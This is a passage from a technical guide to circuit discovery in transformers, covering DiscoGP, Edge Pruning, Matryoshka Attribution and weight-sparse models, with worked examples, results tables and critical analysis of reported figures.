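| Weight masks only | 98.4% | 57.5% | 1.87% | 100% |
| DiscoGP | 100% | 49.2% | 1.79% | 2.03% |

On six grammatical agreement tasks, DiscoGP's circuits were 95.1% to 99.7% accurate with at most 1.6% of the weights and 6.2% of the edges. DiscoGP was sometimes much more accurate than edge masks alone. On prompts such as "Rebecca was criticizing those good", where the next word should be plural, edge masks alone reached 50.3% and DiscoGP reached 95.5%. Weight masks alone reached 94.7%, so nearly all of that gain came from masking weights.

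The remainder's accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. On IOI, ACDC's remainder is at chance even though ACDC doesn't train it to fail and the circuit itself does no better than chance. Setting a few hundred edges to zero may break the task whichever edges they are, so the test needs a comparison with random sets of edges of the same size. In the 2024 version, the remainder for the agreement tasks was right only 26% of the time. Since chance is 50%, that remainder could still distinguish the two forms and tended to choose the wrong one.

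Yu and colleagues report preserving 93–100% of the model's performance. The 93% is accuracy on the training prompts for factual questions such as "The capital city of Canada is", averaged over 12 kinds of fact. On the test prompts, the 12 published figures average 77.6%. For one kind, naming the region a city is the capital of, accuracy falls from 94.6% to 57.7%. Yu and colleagues expected a gap because factual knowledge is dispersed through the model. A mask trained on some facts apparently keeps weights that are specific to those facts.

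They also report that DiscoGP beats ACDC under mean ablation, with 100% accuracy against 51.6%. But ACDC's accuracy and edge count in that comparison are the same as its zero-ablation results on IOI, and its KL divergence and remainder accuracy are the same as those for one of the agreement tasks. This looks like a copying error, so the comparison is not reliable.

More encouragingly, circuits can be combined. When Yu and colleagues merged the masks for two agreement tasks, the merged circuit was 80% to 100% accurate on each.

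The circuits are still large, since 1.79% of the roughly 85 million weights outside GPT-2 Small's embeddings is about 1.5 million weights. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) trains only DiscoGP's edge masks, which makes the circuits easier to analyse and to compare with ACDC's.

### DiscoGP on speech models

In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two networks that convert recorded speech into vectors. These encoders don't predict words, so a one-layer classifier turns their vectors into answers. The table gives accuracy on test recordings. The last column is for masks trained on a network with random weights.

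| Task | Encoder | Full encoder | Masked encoder | Masked random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vowels | HuBERT | 79.8% | 89.2% | 77.3% |
| 15 vowels | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 85.6% | 74.3% |
| 24 consonants | HuBERT | 78.2% | 79.4% | 57.4% |
| 24 consonants | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 48.1% | 81.2% | 57.6% |
| Keywords | HuBERT | 97.8% | 91.4% | 79.7% |
| Keywords | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8% | 94.1% | 78.1% |

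The masked encoders kept 2.7% to 7.6% of the weights and 0.6% to 7% of the edges. Wei and colleagues argue that the gap between the last two columns reflects what the encoders learned in their original training. That is reasonable, but the last column also shows that choosing which random weights to keep was enough to recognise vowels and consonants better than the full Wav2Vec 2.0 encoder did. Mask training of this kind can evidently create an ability, so a circuit that is 30 points more accurate than the full encoder does not describe how that encoder classified vowels. Wei and colleagues compare the extra training to fine-tuning. Replacing the trained classifier with a fixed random one made little difference, so the improvement did not come from the classifier.

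Memory limits DiscoGP on larger models. The number of edge switches grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer, and HuBERT with edge masks does not fit on a 24 GB graphics card. Wei and colleagues tried masking fewer connections. A moderate reduction lowered HuBERT's vowel accuracy from 89.2% to 84.5%, but the largest reduction lowered its consonant accuracy to 8.3%.

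### A fixed price for each part

DiscoGP controls circuit size with a penalty of fixed strength $\lambda$. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the number of parts, a part is worth keeping when removing it would raise the rest of the loss by more than $\lambda$. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ but does not know in advance how many parts will be left.

An L0 penalty counts every part whose mask value is not zero. An L1 penalty adds up the mask values, so a part with a value of 0.5 counts as half a part. The two penalties are equal when every value is 0 or 1. While values are still in between, turning many parts down partway lowers the L1 penalty, but only removing parts entirely lowers the L0 penalty.

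The strength of the sparsity penalty on each part also depends on how the code averages. DiscoGP's formula sums the loss over prompts, so doubling the number of prompts in a batch halves the penalty's strength relative to the loss. Its penalty averages weights and edges separately, and GPT-2 Small has about 2,600 times as many weights as edges, so removing one edge lowers the penalty as much as removing about 2,600 weights. Haider and colleagues likewise use a separate penalty for each level, from whole blocks down to neurons, so the researcher chooses the balance between levels.

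### A target sparsity

Bhaskar and colleagues specify the sparsity they want and let training find the price. If $t$ is the target and $s$ the mask's current expected sparsity, their method adds

$$L_s=\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

to the loss. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to lower the total, while gradient ascent adjusts the two multipliers to raise it. With a step size of $\eta$, the basic updates are

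$$\lambda_1\leftarrow\lambda_1+\eta\,(t-s),\qquad \lambda_2\leftarrow\lambda_2+\eta\,(t-s)^2.$$

Suppose the target sparsity $t$ is 0.99, the actual sparsity $s$ is stuck at 0.90, $\eta$ is 1 and both multipliers start at zero. At first there is no pressure to remove anything. After ten steps, $\lambda_1$ is 0.9 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.081, so the pressure towards higher sparsity, $\lambda_1+2\lambda_2(t-s)$, is about 0.91. It keeps growing until parts start to close.

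If the mask overshoots the target sparsity, $t-s$ becomes negative and $\lambda_1$ starts to fall. If training settles at the target, $\lambda_1$ equals the rate at which the task loss rises with sparsity. A fixed penalty would have needed this same coefficient to produce a circuit of the same size, so the method saves the researcher from searching for it.

The method can respond slowly. If $\lambda_1$ has reached 0.9 and the sparsity overshoots to 0.995, $\lambda_1$ falls by only 0.005 per step and would take 180 steps to return to zero. Meanwhile, useful parts may close too firmly to reopen. The target applies to the mask's expected sparsity during training, which can differ from the sparsity of the final circuit. Arora and colleagues allow targets above 1 in their version for nodes. No mask can reach such a target, so $\lambda_1$ keeps rising until training ends, and the target in effect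 sets the strength of the pressure.

### Matryoshka Attribution: one ranking for every size

The researcher can also fix the number of parts in the circuit, $k$, in advance. Training then needs no sparsity penalty, because it can only change which parts the circuit contains. But if $k$ is too small for any circuit to work, the only sign is a loss that stays high. Finding out how the loss depends on size takes a separate run for each $k$, just as it does for each penalty or target.

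Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, covers all circuit sizes in one run. Each of the $N$ parts has a score $s_i$ that starts at zero. A training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a budget $k$ at random between 1 and $N-1$, along with a prompt and its corrupted partner.
2. Find the number $c$ for which $\sum_i\sigma(s_i+c)=k$. The sum rises with $c$, so repeatedly halving an interval finds it quickly.
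3. Set each switch to $\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c)$ and run the model, blending each part's normal value with its value on the partner prompt in that proportion.
4. Compute the loss, which in most of their experiments is minus the logit difference.
5. Backpropagate to the scores and update them.

Suppose three parts have scores 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, $c$ is about −1.11 and the switches are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, $c$ is about 1.11 and the switches are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every switch opens further as the budget grows, but their order stays the same. After training, the researcher sorts the scores once. The 100 highest-scoring parts form the 100-part circuit, and all of them are also in the 1,000-part circuit.

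Because the switches must add up to $k$, opening one means closing others. The gradient reflects this:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,(g_i-\bar g).$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to switch $i$, and $\bar g$ is the average slope over all parts, weighted by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. A part's score rises only if opening it lowers the loss more than average. The factor in front is largest for half-open switches, so the scores of parts near the current cut change most.

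A single ranking can't always give the best circuit at every size. If the best one-part circuit is {c} and the best two-part circuit is {a, b}, no ranking gives both. To see how often this matters, Arora and colleagues trained ordinary masks separately at many sizes and measured how much of each smaller circuit was also in the larger ones. The average was 97% for masks with an L1 penalty and 90% for a node version of Bhaskar and colleagues' method, though the node version's average fell to 80% on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Using a single ranking therefore seems to lose little on most of these tasks.

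### The link to integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the 2017 attribution method behind EAP-IG, averages slopes along the straight line between a baseline and the actual input.

At the first step of Matryoshka Attribution all scores are equal, so every switch is open by the same amount, $t=k/N$. Drawing $k$ at random therefore picks a random point on the line from the fully corrupted model ($t=0$) to the intact one ($t=1$). Arora and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent and for large $N$, the expected first update is proportional to

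$$-\left(G_i-\frac1N\sum_j G_j\right),\qquad G_i=\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,g_i(t)\,dt.$$

This is integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the line, minus the average over all parts. The extra weight comes from the sigmoid's slope, which is $t(1-t)$ when a switch is open by $t$.

In the three-part example, ordinary attribution scores every part zero. At position $t$ along the line, the output's slope is $1-t^2$ for c and $t(1-t)$ for a and b. Weighting and integrating these slopes gives 0.7 for c and 0.2 each for a and b, so c ranks highest from the first update.

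From the second step on, the method differs from integrated gradients because parts with higher scores have more open masks. Each new gradient is therefore computed on a model in which the likely circuit is more intact than the rest. A version that never fed the scores back into the masks did clearly worse on average.

### Schedules, starting values and tuning

Most methods start with little sparsity pressure and increase it gradually, because full pressure from the start would mask out parts of the network before it was clear from the loss which ones matter. Arora and colleagues found that Bhaskar and colleagues' code phases in the sparsity term over 83% of training and the learning rate over the first 7%.

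In Matryoshka Attribution, the equivalent choice is how to draw $k$. If $k$ is drawn uniformly over GPT-2 Small's 32,923 edges, only 1% of training steps (about 50 in a run of 5,000) use circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer. Drawing the logarithm of $k$ uniformly raises that share to about 56%. With edge masks, this change raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.95, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The method draws $k$ uniformly by default, but the logarithmic draw is better for finding small circuits.

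Starting values matter most when removed parts are set to zero. If every switch starts with an even chance of being on, the first pass removes about half the model, and the gradients are a poor guide to how the intact model works. A starting value of $l=4.6$ in DiscoGP's formula keeps each part with a probability of 99%. Matryoshka Attribution can start every score at zero because its random budgets range from nearly everything corrupted to nearly everything intact.

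The optimiser's settings can matter too. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients plus a small constant. With the usual constant of $10^{-8}$, the first update depends only on the gradient's sign, so the mask value of a neuron with a negligible effect changes as much as that of an important one. Arora and colleagues raised the constant to $10^{-2}$ for neurons and autoencoder latents, which gave much better small circuits. For whole heads and blocks, they only had to tune the learning rate, and many values worked.

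The older methods use most of their compute searching over sizes. Matryoshka Attribution took 500 steps for heads and blocks and 5,000 for edges. The node version of Bhaskar and colleagues' method took 3,000 steps for each sparsity, and Arora and colleagues estimate that covering all sizes with it took about 50 times as much compute as their own method. Repeating Matryoshka Attribution with three random seeds gave nearly identical scores on most tasks, but on one set of science questions the standard deviation was 17% of the mean, so a few repeats are worthwhile.

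Another way to save time is to run attribution first and train masks only on the edges it keeps. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* reports that such a combination is 46% faster than its baselines without loss of faithfulness. However, attribution may discard redundant parts, which mask training then cannot recover.

### From a soft mask to a definite circuit

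The simplest final cut keeps every part whose switch is above a threshold, usually one half. The other option is to rank the parts and search for the smallest $k$ that meets a target loss, as Gao and colleagues do. With 32,923 edges, a binary search takes about 15 evaluations. It assumes that the loss falls steadily as parts are added, but adding a head that opposes the answer can raise the loss. It is safer to also evaluate a range of sizes around the result, on validation prompts rather than the training set.

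A soft mask can perform well and still give a useless circuit after the cut. Suppose 100 parts each add 0.04 to the logit difference when fully on and nothing when off. With every switch at about 0.5, the logit difference is about 2, and the L1 penalty is about the same as for 50 parts fully on. A threshold of 0.5 would keep all 100 parts if the switches were at 0.51, doubling the logit difference to 4, but would keep none if they were at 0.49, reducing it to 0. Keeping the top 50 brings the logit difference back to 2, but the choice of those 50 is arbitrary.

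Switches with values near 0 can also matter together. A thousand switches at 0.05 pass on as much signal in total as 50 switches at 1, and a threshold removes all of it. Masks that are always 0 or 1 in training have a similar problem. If a thousand parts each have a 5% chance of being on, about 50 of them are on in each pass, but none is in the final circuit.

Partial mask values cause a further problem in transformers such as GPT-2, which rescales the vector entering each component to a standard size. If every edge into a component has a mask value of 0.1 and the removed share is replaced by zero, the rescaling almost exactly restores the original input. The L1 penalty on those edges falls by 90%, as if 90% of them had been removed, even though the component still receives nearly the same information. A threshold of one half would then remove all of those edges and cut off the component's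 input.

Matryoshka Attribution can have the same gap, as in the example above, where it spread a budget of 1 over three parts. Arora and colleagues therefore evaluate their circuits only with hard masks. They also tried training with hard masks, which gave slightly better average scores than soft masks for edges. For heads and blocks, the scores were slightly worse, and one simple version, which passed the gradient straight through the cut, ranked the parts no better than chance on IOI in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B.

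Researchers should report the loss after the cut, with every remaining switch at exactly 1 and every other part fully replaced, because the soft mask's loss does not measure the quality of the circuit. If the loss is much higher after the cut than before it, the usual remedy is more training with sharper switches. When only a few parts lie near the threshold, testing them one at a time takes little compute and may be enough.

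## Worked example: edge masks on GPT-2 Small and CodeLlama-13B

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) masks edges and uses interchange ablation. It trains hard concrete switches to minimize the KL divergence from the full model while aiming for a target sparsity. It was the first mask-learning method applied to a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Storing every output separately

In an ordinary transformer, later components need only the running sum, so the program can discard the separate outputs that went into it. With edge masks, one sum is no longer enough. Suppose a name mover head keeps its edge from an S-inhibition head, while another head in the same layer loses its edge from it. The name mover must receive the S-inhibition head's clean output and the other head its corrupted output, so the two heads need different inputs. In general, component $i$ computes

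$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j}\big[\tilde{y}_j + z_{ji}\,(y_j - \tilde{y}_j)\big]\Big),$$

where $j$ runs over everything upstream of $i$, $z_{ji}$ is the switch on the edge from $j$ to $i$, $\tilde{y}_j$ is the output of $j$ on the partner prompt, and $j = 0$ stands for the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Each input is its own weighted sum, so the program has to keep every term until the last component has read it. The documentation of the published code, Princeton NLP's *Edge Pruning For Circuit Discovery*, compares this store to an outbox for every node.

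Memory use is easy to estimate for GPT-2 Small. The standard runs used batches of 32 prompts, each padded to 64 tokens, with 768 numbers per token. At four bytes per number, one copy of the running sum takes about 6.3 MB. The model's 157 separate outputs (the embeddings, 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) take about 1 GB, and those from the corrupted run take about another 1 GB. The 445 separately mixed inputs add 2.8 GB, and the backward pass needs many more intermediate values. This helps explain why edge masks needed 33 GB in the comparison by Haider and colleagues.

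The switches take up almost no memory, even in a large model. CodeLlama-13B has fewer than four million of them, compared with 13 billion weights. The stored outputs take up more, because the model has 1,641 of them, each nearly seven times as wide as an output in GPT-2 Small.

Wei and colleagues reduced the size of DiscoGP's edge masks by letting each query, key and value read only from the most recent two blocks. By their formula, this cuts the number of edge switches in a model with 40 layers of 40 heads from 3.9 million to about 430,000. However, it also rules out long-range edges into the heads before training starts, and those edges are the reason for storing the outputs separately.

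### Node masks and a target above 1

Edge Pruning began with edge masks alone, but training had difficulty reaching high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore gave each node a switch too. An edge's effective switch is the product of its own switch and that of the node it comes from:

$$\tilde{z}_{ji} = z_{ji}\,z_j.$$

Closing a node's switch removes all its outgoing edges at once. For a head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, that is 409 edges, which training would otherwise have to remove one by one. Because node switches can only remove edges, Bhaskar and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty need only cover the edge switches. But their appendix lists node targets of 0.68 to 0.72 for the GPT-2 runs, and the code has an option for a separate node penalty. The published run scripts are therefore a better guide than the main text for repeating the experiments.

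The Lagrangian term from the previous section pushes the mask towards a target sparsity, which rises linearly from 0 to its final value over most of the run. The runs usually ended slightly below the target. Bhaskar and colleagues recommend a final target above 1, which no mask can reach, so that training keeps pushing towards higher sparsity. They used values up to 1.1 on GPT-2 Small and 1.2 on CodeLlama-13B. With such a target, the researcher learns the circuit's actual size only after the run.

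### From data to finished circuit

A GPT-2 run goes as follows.

1. Write each clean prompt and its corrupted partner into a file, with the word to predict marked in both. The code also accepts labels for training and validation examples. Without them it uses the whole file for both, so the validation score cannot reveal overfitting.
2. Freeze the model and turn off dropout, the random disabling of units during training, because it makes the optimisation noisy.
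3. Train the switches for 3,000 steps with Adam, raising the target over the first 2,500. The learning rate is 0.8 for both the switches and the penalty's multipliers.
4. Average all the mask values. If the average is 0.03, search for the threshold that keeps exactly 3% of the entries. The thresholds usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8.
5. Set the surviving switches to 1 and the others to 0, and score the circuit on the test prompts.

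A typical run took about 45 minutes on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), which applied Edge Pruning to another transformer, points out that the threshold in step 4 doesn't force the surviving edges to form a path from the input to the output. Some edges may lead to a node whose output no other part of the circuit reads. Others may come from a node that receives only corrupted inputs, so its output equals its corrupted value whether or not the edge is in the circuit. Deleting both kinds doesn't change the circuit's output, so researchers should do it before reporting the circuit's size.

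### Results on GPT-2 Small

The largest gains came on IOI with 30 sentence templates. A circuit with 98.8% sparsity matched the faithfulness and task performance of ACDC's circuit at 96.8%. It has roughly 400 edges, while ACDC's has roughly 1,050, or 2.65 times as many. The next table compares the methods at 96.6% sparsity with different amounts of training data. All runs used one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Seconds | KL, 400 examples | Seconds | KL, 100,000 examples | Seconds |
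|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 | 0.88 | 40,759 | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 | 3.66 | 43 | 3.78 | 12,260 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 | 0.22 | 2,931 | 0.20 | 3,042 |

ACDC's divergence of 0.92 is worse than the 0.69 that Bhaskar and colleagues give for choosing between the two names at random. EAP's figures are very high partly because the metric is KL divergence, which EAP cannot use as its objective. But Edge Pruning's circuits also performed best on the tasks themselves, measured by the logit difference or, for greater-than, a difference in probabilities.

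ACDC's run time roughly doubled when the number of examples doubled. At that rate, 100,000 examples would take about four months. Edge Pruning's run time hardly changed because the number of steps was fixed. At 32 prompts per step, 3,000 steps cover 96,000 prompts, which is 480 passes through 200 examples or almost one pass through 100,000. The extra data lowered the divergence only from 0.25 to 0.20, which suggests that a few hundred examples are nearly enough for IOI. A more varied behaviour may need more examples, and the nearly constant run time would be useful there.

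Haider and colleagues list 46 minutes for edge masks, which matches the 2,756 seconds in this table. They probably took the figure from here, so the speed advantage they report for node masks may partly reflect different hardware.

On the greater-than task, Edge Pruning was also clearly more faithful than the other two methods, especially at high sparsity, although EAP still did fairly well at 99.5% sparsity. The scores for this task compare only the probabilities of the 100 two-digit endings, so they don't reflect any probability that the circuit moves to other words.

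On the easier tasks, gendered pronouns and IOI with one template, Edge Pruning did about as well as the other methods at lower sparsity and slightly better at higher sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that testing edges one at a time, or with a linear approximation, works well enough when there is only one template or the answer is just "he" or "she". For such a task, EAP is a reasonable first choice because it runs in seconds.

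Edge Pruning's circuits matched the manually found ones about as well as ACDC's did, slightly better on IOI and slightly worse on greater-than. Across 12 random starts, Edge Pruning's circuits had consistent sparsity and divergence but shared only some of their edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether the edges in a circuit matter to the full model. They removed each edge once from the circuit and once from the full model, and measured the KL divergence each time. The two effects had a nearly linear relationship, and every edge that mattered to the full model also mattered to the circuit. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, perhaps because the full model had backups for them. The check covers only edges that the mask kept, so it cannot detect important edges that the mask left out.

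### Two programs with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit for IOI, so Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two transformers whose circuits are known because the Tracr compiler built them from short programs. One is the two-layer model from the discussion of ablation above, and the other is a three-layer model that reverses a list. With removed edges set to zero, Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly.

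This is a useful check that the method works, but it doesn't distinguish Edge Pruning from other methods. Conmy and colleagues had reported that ACDC fully recovers the circuits of these toy models with zero ablation. The three methods that Miller and colleagues tested also succeeded with a matching ablation.

The list-reversing program also took some tuning. It was easy to set the penalty too low or too high until Bhaskar and colleagues raised the number of steps to 6,000, twice as many as for GPT-2 Small. A researcher who knows the correct circuit can see when the settings are wrong, but on an ordinary language model they can judge the settings only by the loss and the size of the circuit.

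### CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues had CodeLlama-13B evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)", with three to six truth values each. They chose this task so they could prompt the model with either an instruction or three solved examples, and test whether it uses the same mechanism in both cases.

They trained one mask for each version on 3,840 expressions for 6,000 steps. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs (about 1,120 GPU-hours) and used 600 GB of CPU memory. To fit the model in GPU memory, they split it across the GPUs, stored numbers in two bytes each, and recomputed some intermediate values in the backward pass instead of keeping them. Princeton NLP warns that a bug sometimes makes the loss start as a large negative number in runs across several machines. Restarting the run fixes it.

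The table gives the results. "Agreement" is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Agreement, instruction | Agreement, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% | 90.00% | 79.00% |
| Trained on examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% | 84.50% | 91.25% |
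| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% | 79.75% | 72.50% |

On its own kind of prompt, each circuit comes within three percentage points of the model's accuracy with less than 0.04% of the edges, but the circuits agree with the model less often than the accuracies suggest. The instruction circuit is 2.75 points less accurate than the model, but it gives a different answer on 10% of the prompts. If both nearly always answer "True" or "False", then on about 6% of all prompts the model is right and the circuit is wrong, and on about 4% the reverse is true. The model errs on only 18% of the prompts, so the circuit fails to reproduce about a fifth of the model's mistakes. For the circuit trained on examples, the same calculation gives nearly a third. The circuits therefore reproduce the model's correct answers more reliably than its mistakes.

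All the scores are multiples of a quarter of a percentage point, so they probably come from 400 prompts rather than the full test set of 3,070. The standard error of each accuracy would then be up to about two points, nearly as large as the gaps between the circuits and the model.

The table may also undercount the edges in CodeLlama-13B's circuits. Counted in the same way as GPT-2 Small's removable edges, CodeLlama-13B has 3,877,661, which is 4,841 more than the table gives. The difference is exactly the number of edges that come from the embeddings. The published code has an option that always keeps these edges. If the CodeLlama runs used it, every component received the words of the clean prompt directly, and each circuit had up to 4,841 more edges than the table lists. The circuits would then be several times larger, but would still contain less than 0.2% of the model's edges.

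The circuits share 653 edges, 62.7% of the smaller one. Bhaskar and colleagues report that this is over 1,700 times the overlap expected by chance, although their own counts give about 1,660. They conclude that a shared mechanism explains much of the model's performance with both kinds of prompt. They add that other components must be involved, since each circuit loses accuracy on the other kind of prompt and the shared edges do even worse.

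However, random edges are a weak comparison because the shared edges could include ones that the model uses for almost any prompt. A third circuit for an unrelated task would have tested this. The two CodeLlama circuits have an overlap of 0.35, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit. On GPT-2 Small, runs that differed only in their random start typically had an overlap of 0.5 to 0.7. Without repeated CodeLlama runs on the same kind of prompt, it is unclear how much of the difference between its two circuits comes from the prompts and how much is ordinary variation between runs.

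### Attribution first, edge masks second

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning to save time. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* tried this on IOI in GPT-2 Small. The hybrid method first scores all edges with EAP and masks out those with the lowest scores, using a generous threshold. It then rescales the scores to between −1 and 1 and uses them to set the starting values of the switches, so training begins with a rough ranking. These are the results at about 94% sparsity:

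| Method | KL | Logit difference | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | – | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.190 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.188 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning alone and was nearly as faithful. Its score against the manual circuit was slightly lower (0.759 compared with 0.772). It also kept four S-inhibition heads, whereas EAP alone lost some of them at high sparsity. These heads work with others, so they get low scores individually. The generous threshold keeps them for the second stage, where training can detect their joint effect.

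The saving is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task in one small model, and the paper doesn't explain why training became faster. The paper also uses an untuned threshold, which determines how much the first stage can wrongly discard.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, also used attribution scores, here from EAP-IG, as starting values for Edge Pruning, but they left every edge available for training. They trained for 1,000 steps instead of 3,000. Compared with EAP-IG alone, the circuits' average performance across sizes rose clearly for IOI in GPT-2 Small but hardly changed on two tasks in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They didn't compare this with the usual starting values, so their results don't show how much the attribution scores helped. Setting starting values is still the safer way to use attribution scores, because training can restore an edge that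 EAP-IG underrated.

### Reading circuits of this size

A circuit that keeps few of a model's edges can still use many of its components. Haider and colleagues counted the nodes in Edge Pruning's circuits for GPT-2 Small and found that the IOI circuit used 82 of the 144 heads. The circuits for gendered pronouns and greater-than used 40 and 36 heads, and all three circuits kept every MLP block.

Bhaskar and colleagues drew only their sparsest circuits, because denser ones would not fit in a figure of reasonable size. The drawn circuits perform worse than those in their main results. The gendered-pronoun circuit has about 70 edges and picks the right pronoun only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. The greater-than circuit has about 75 edges and a KL divergence of 0.40.

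The CodeLlama-13B analysis covers one pair of heads. A head in layer 8 attends from the operator ("and" or "or") to the token just before it. A head in layer 10 attends from the value after the operator back to the operator, where it can read the first head's output. Together, the two heads could evaluate a simple expression such as "True and False".

The same attention pattern appears when the left side is a long bracketed expression that the model has not yet evaluated. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that the model guesses the bracket's value, continues, and checks the guess later. They say this hypothesis needs to be tested with careful interventions, since attention patterns show where a head reads from but not what it computes.

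"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" acknowledges that circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret fully, and that even a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent how the full model computes its answer. It recommends checking anything learned from a circuit on the full model wherever possible.

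## Worked example: node masks on transformers trained with sparse weights

Edge Pruning looks for small circuits in a model that wasn't trained to have them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI first trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero, then trained node masks to find the circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. A few of these circuits are small enough to draw with every weight shown. The team released the work in November 2025 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

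### Training with almost all weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many purposes. Both are much harder when each neuron has only a few connections.

The training is conventional except for one extra step. After each update, the program sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, including in the embeddings and biases. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Gao and colleagues fix the final number of nonzero weights, so widening a model leaves fewer connections per neuron.

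They also limit the activations mildly, keeping only the largest quarter of the values at each point where they will later apply a mask. A separate dense table adds the frequencies of token pairs to the output, so the sparse weights don't have to memorise them.

The training data is Python code written by two OpenAI models. Of the 35 billion tokens, 10 billion are deliberately simple and repetitive. Gao and colleagues hoped this would make circuits easier to find in small models, but they did not test how much it helped.

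### Pruning a model to one task

Each task has two possible answers. In one task, the model must close a string with a single or a double quote. In another, it must follow `while True` with a colon and `return True` with a new line. The prompts come in pairs, with one prompt for each answer.

The masks are much finer than masks over heads. A node is a single number at one of four places:

- what an attention or MLP block reads from one residual channel, after normalisation;
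- one channel of a head's query, key or value;
- one MLP neuron, after its activation function;
- what a block writes to one residual channel.

An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. The smallest possible MLP circuit is one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel, so it has three nodes and two edges. Each node has a single switch that applies to all prompts and token positions.

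Pruning goes as follows.

1. Give each node a trainable number $\tau$, starting near 0.1 with a little random noise, so that practically every node starts on.
2. Run the model. A node with $\tau > 0$ keeps its value, and any other node takes its average over the pretraining data.
3. Compute the loss, which is the cross-entropy on the correct answer plus $c\,k$, where $k$ is the number of nodes still on. The cost per node $c$ starts at 0.0001, so a hundred nodes must together lower the cross-entropy by at least 0.01 to be worth keeping.
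4. Update every $\tau$ with the surrogate gradient described earlier, then clamp it to between −1 and 1.
5. After training, search by repeated halving for the smallest $k$ whose circuit has a cross-entropy of 0.15. This can be far from the $k$ at which training ended.
6. Fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's final logits.

With this clamp and the initial sharpness of 1, the surrogate slope never falls below 0.197, so a switch that closed by mistake can reopen.

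A cross-entropy of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer on every prompt. But the rescaling in step 6 makes this target easier to reach. If a circuit's logit for the right answer is only 0.5 higher than its logit for the wrong one on every prompt, its cross-entropy between the two answers is 0.47, which misses the target. Multiplying the logits by four lowers the cross-entropy to 0.13, which meets it. Meeting the target therefore shows that the circuit separates the two answers, but it is little evidence that the circuit is as confident as the model.

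For each model and task, Gao and colleagues ran an automatic search over eight settings, including $c$, the learning rate and the starting values, in 32 rounds of eight runs. That is 256 pruning runs per task and 5,120 for all 20 tasks on one model. The first rounds usually gave poor circuits and the last rounds much better ones, so a single run with the published starting settings will probably give a larger circuit than the full search. Gao and colleagues also tried hard concrete switches for pruning but could not beat the step function with them.

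### How small the circuits are

Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges, as a geometric mean over the tasks, than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. This held at every target loss. Training masks also produced much smaller circuits than keeping the nodes with the highest attribution scores.

Part of the 16-fold gap comes from counting edges rather than nodes. Suppose a circuit has ten residual channels and ten neurons that read from them. A dense model has 100 edges between them. If only one weight in ten is nonzero, there are about ten edges for the same number of nodes. Gao and colleagues count edges with good reason, because a reader has to explain each one, but the ratio doesn't show that the sparse model uses fewer neurons for the task.

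The circuits also passed the complement test, at least under mean ablation. Removing a circuit severely raised the loss on its task, even though the circuit contained a tiny fraction of the nodes. Drori (2026) replicated the main results in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* but disputes that the circuits match the model's real computation.

Widening a model while keeping its number of nonzero weights fixed lowered its pretraining loss and shrank its circuits. Making a model of fixed width sparser also shrank its circuits but raised its loss. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable when they scaled models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

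### The string-closing circuit

The easiest circuit to follow decides how to close a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in four steps.

1. The embedding of the opening token, a parenthesis followed by a quote mark, writes to residual channels that distinguish the two kinds of quote.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP block read these channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it gives the type.
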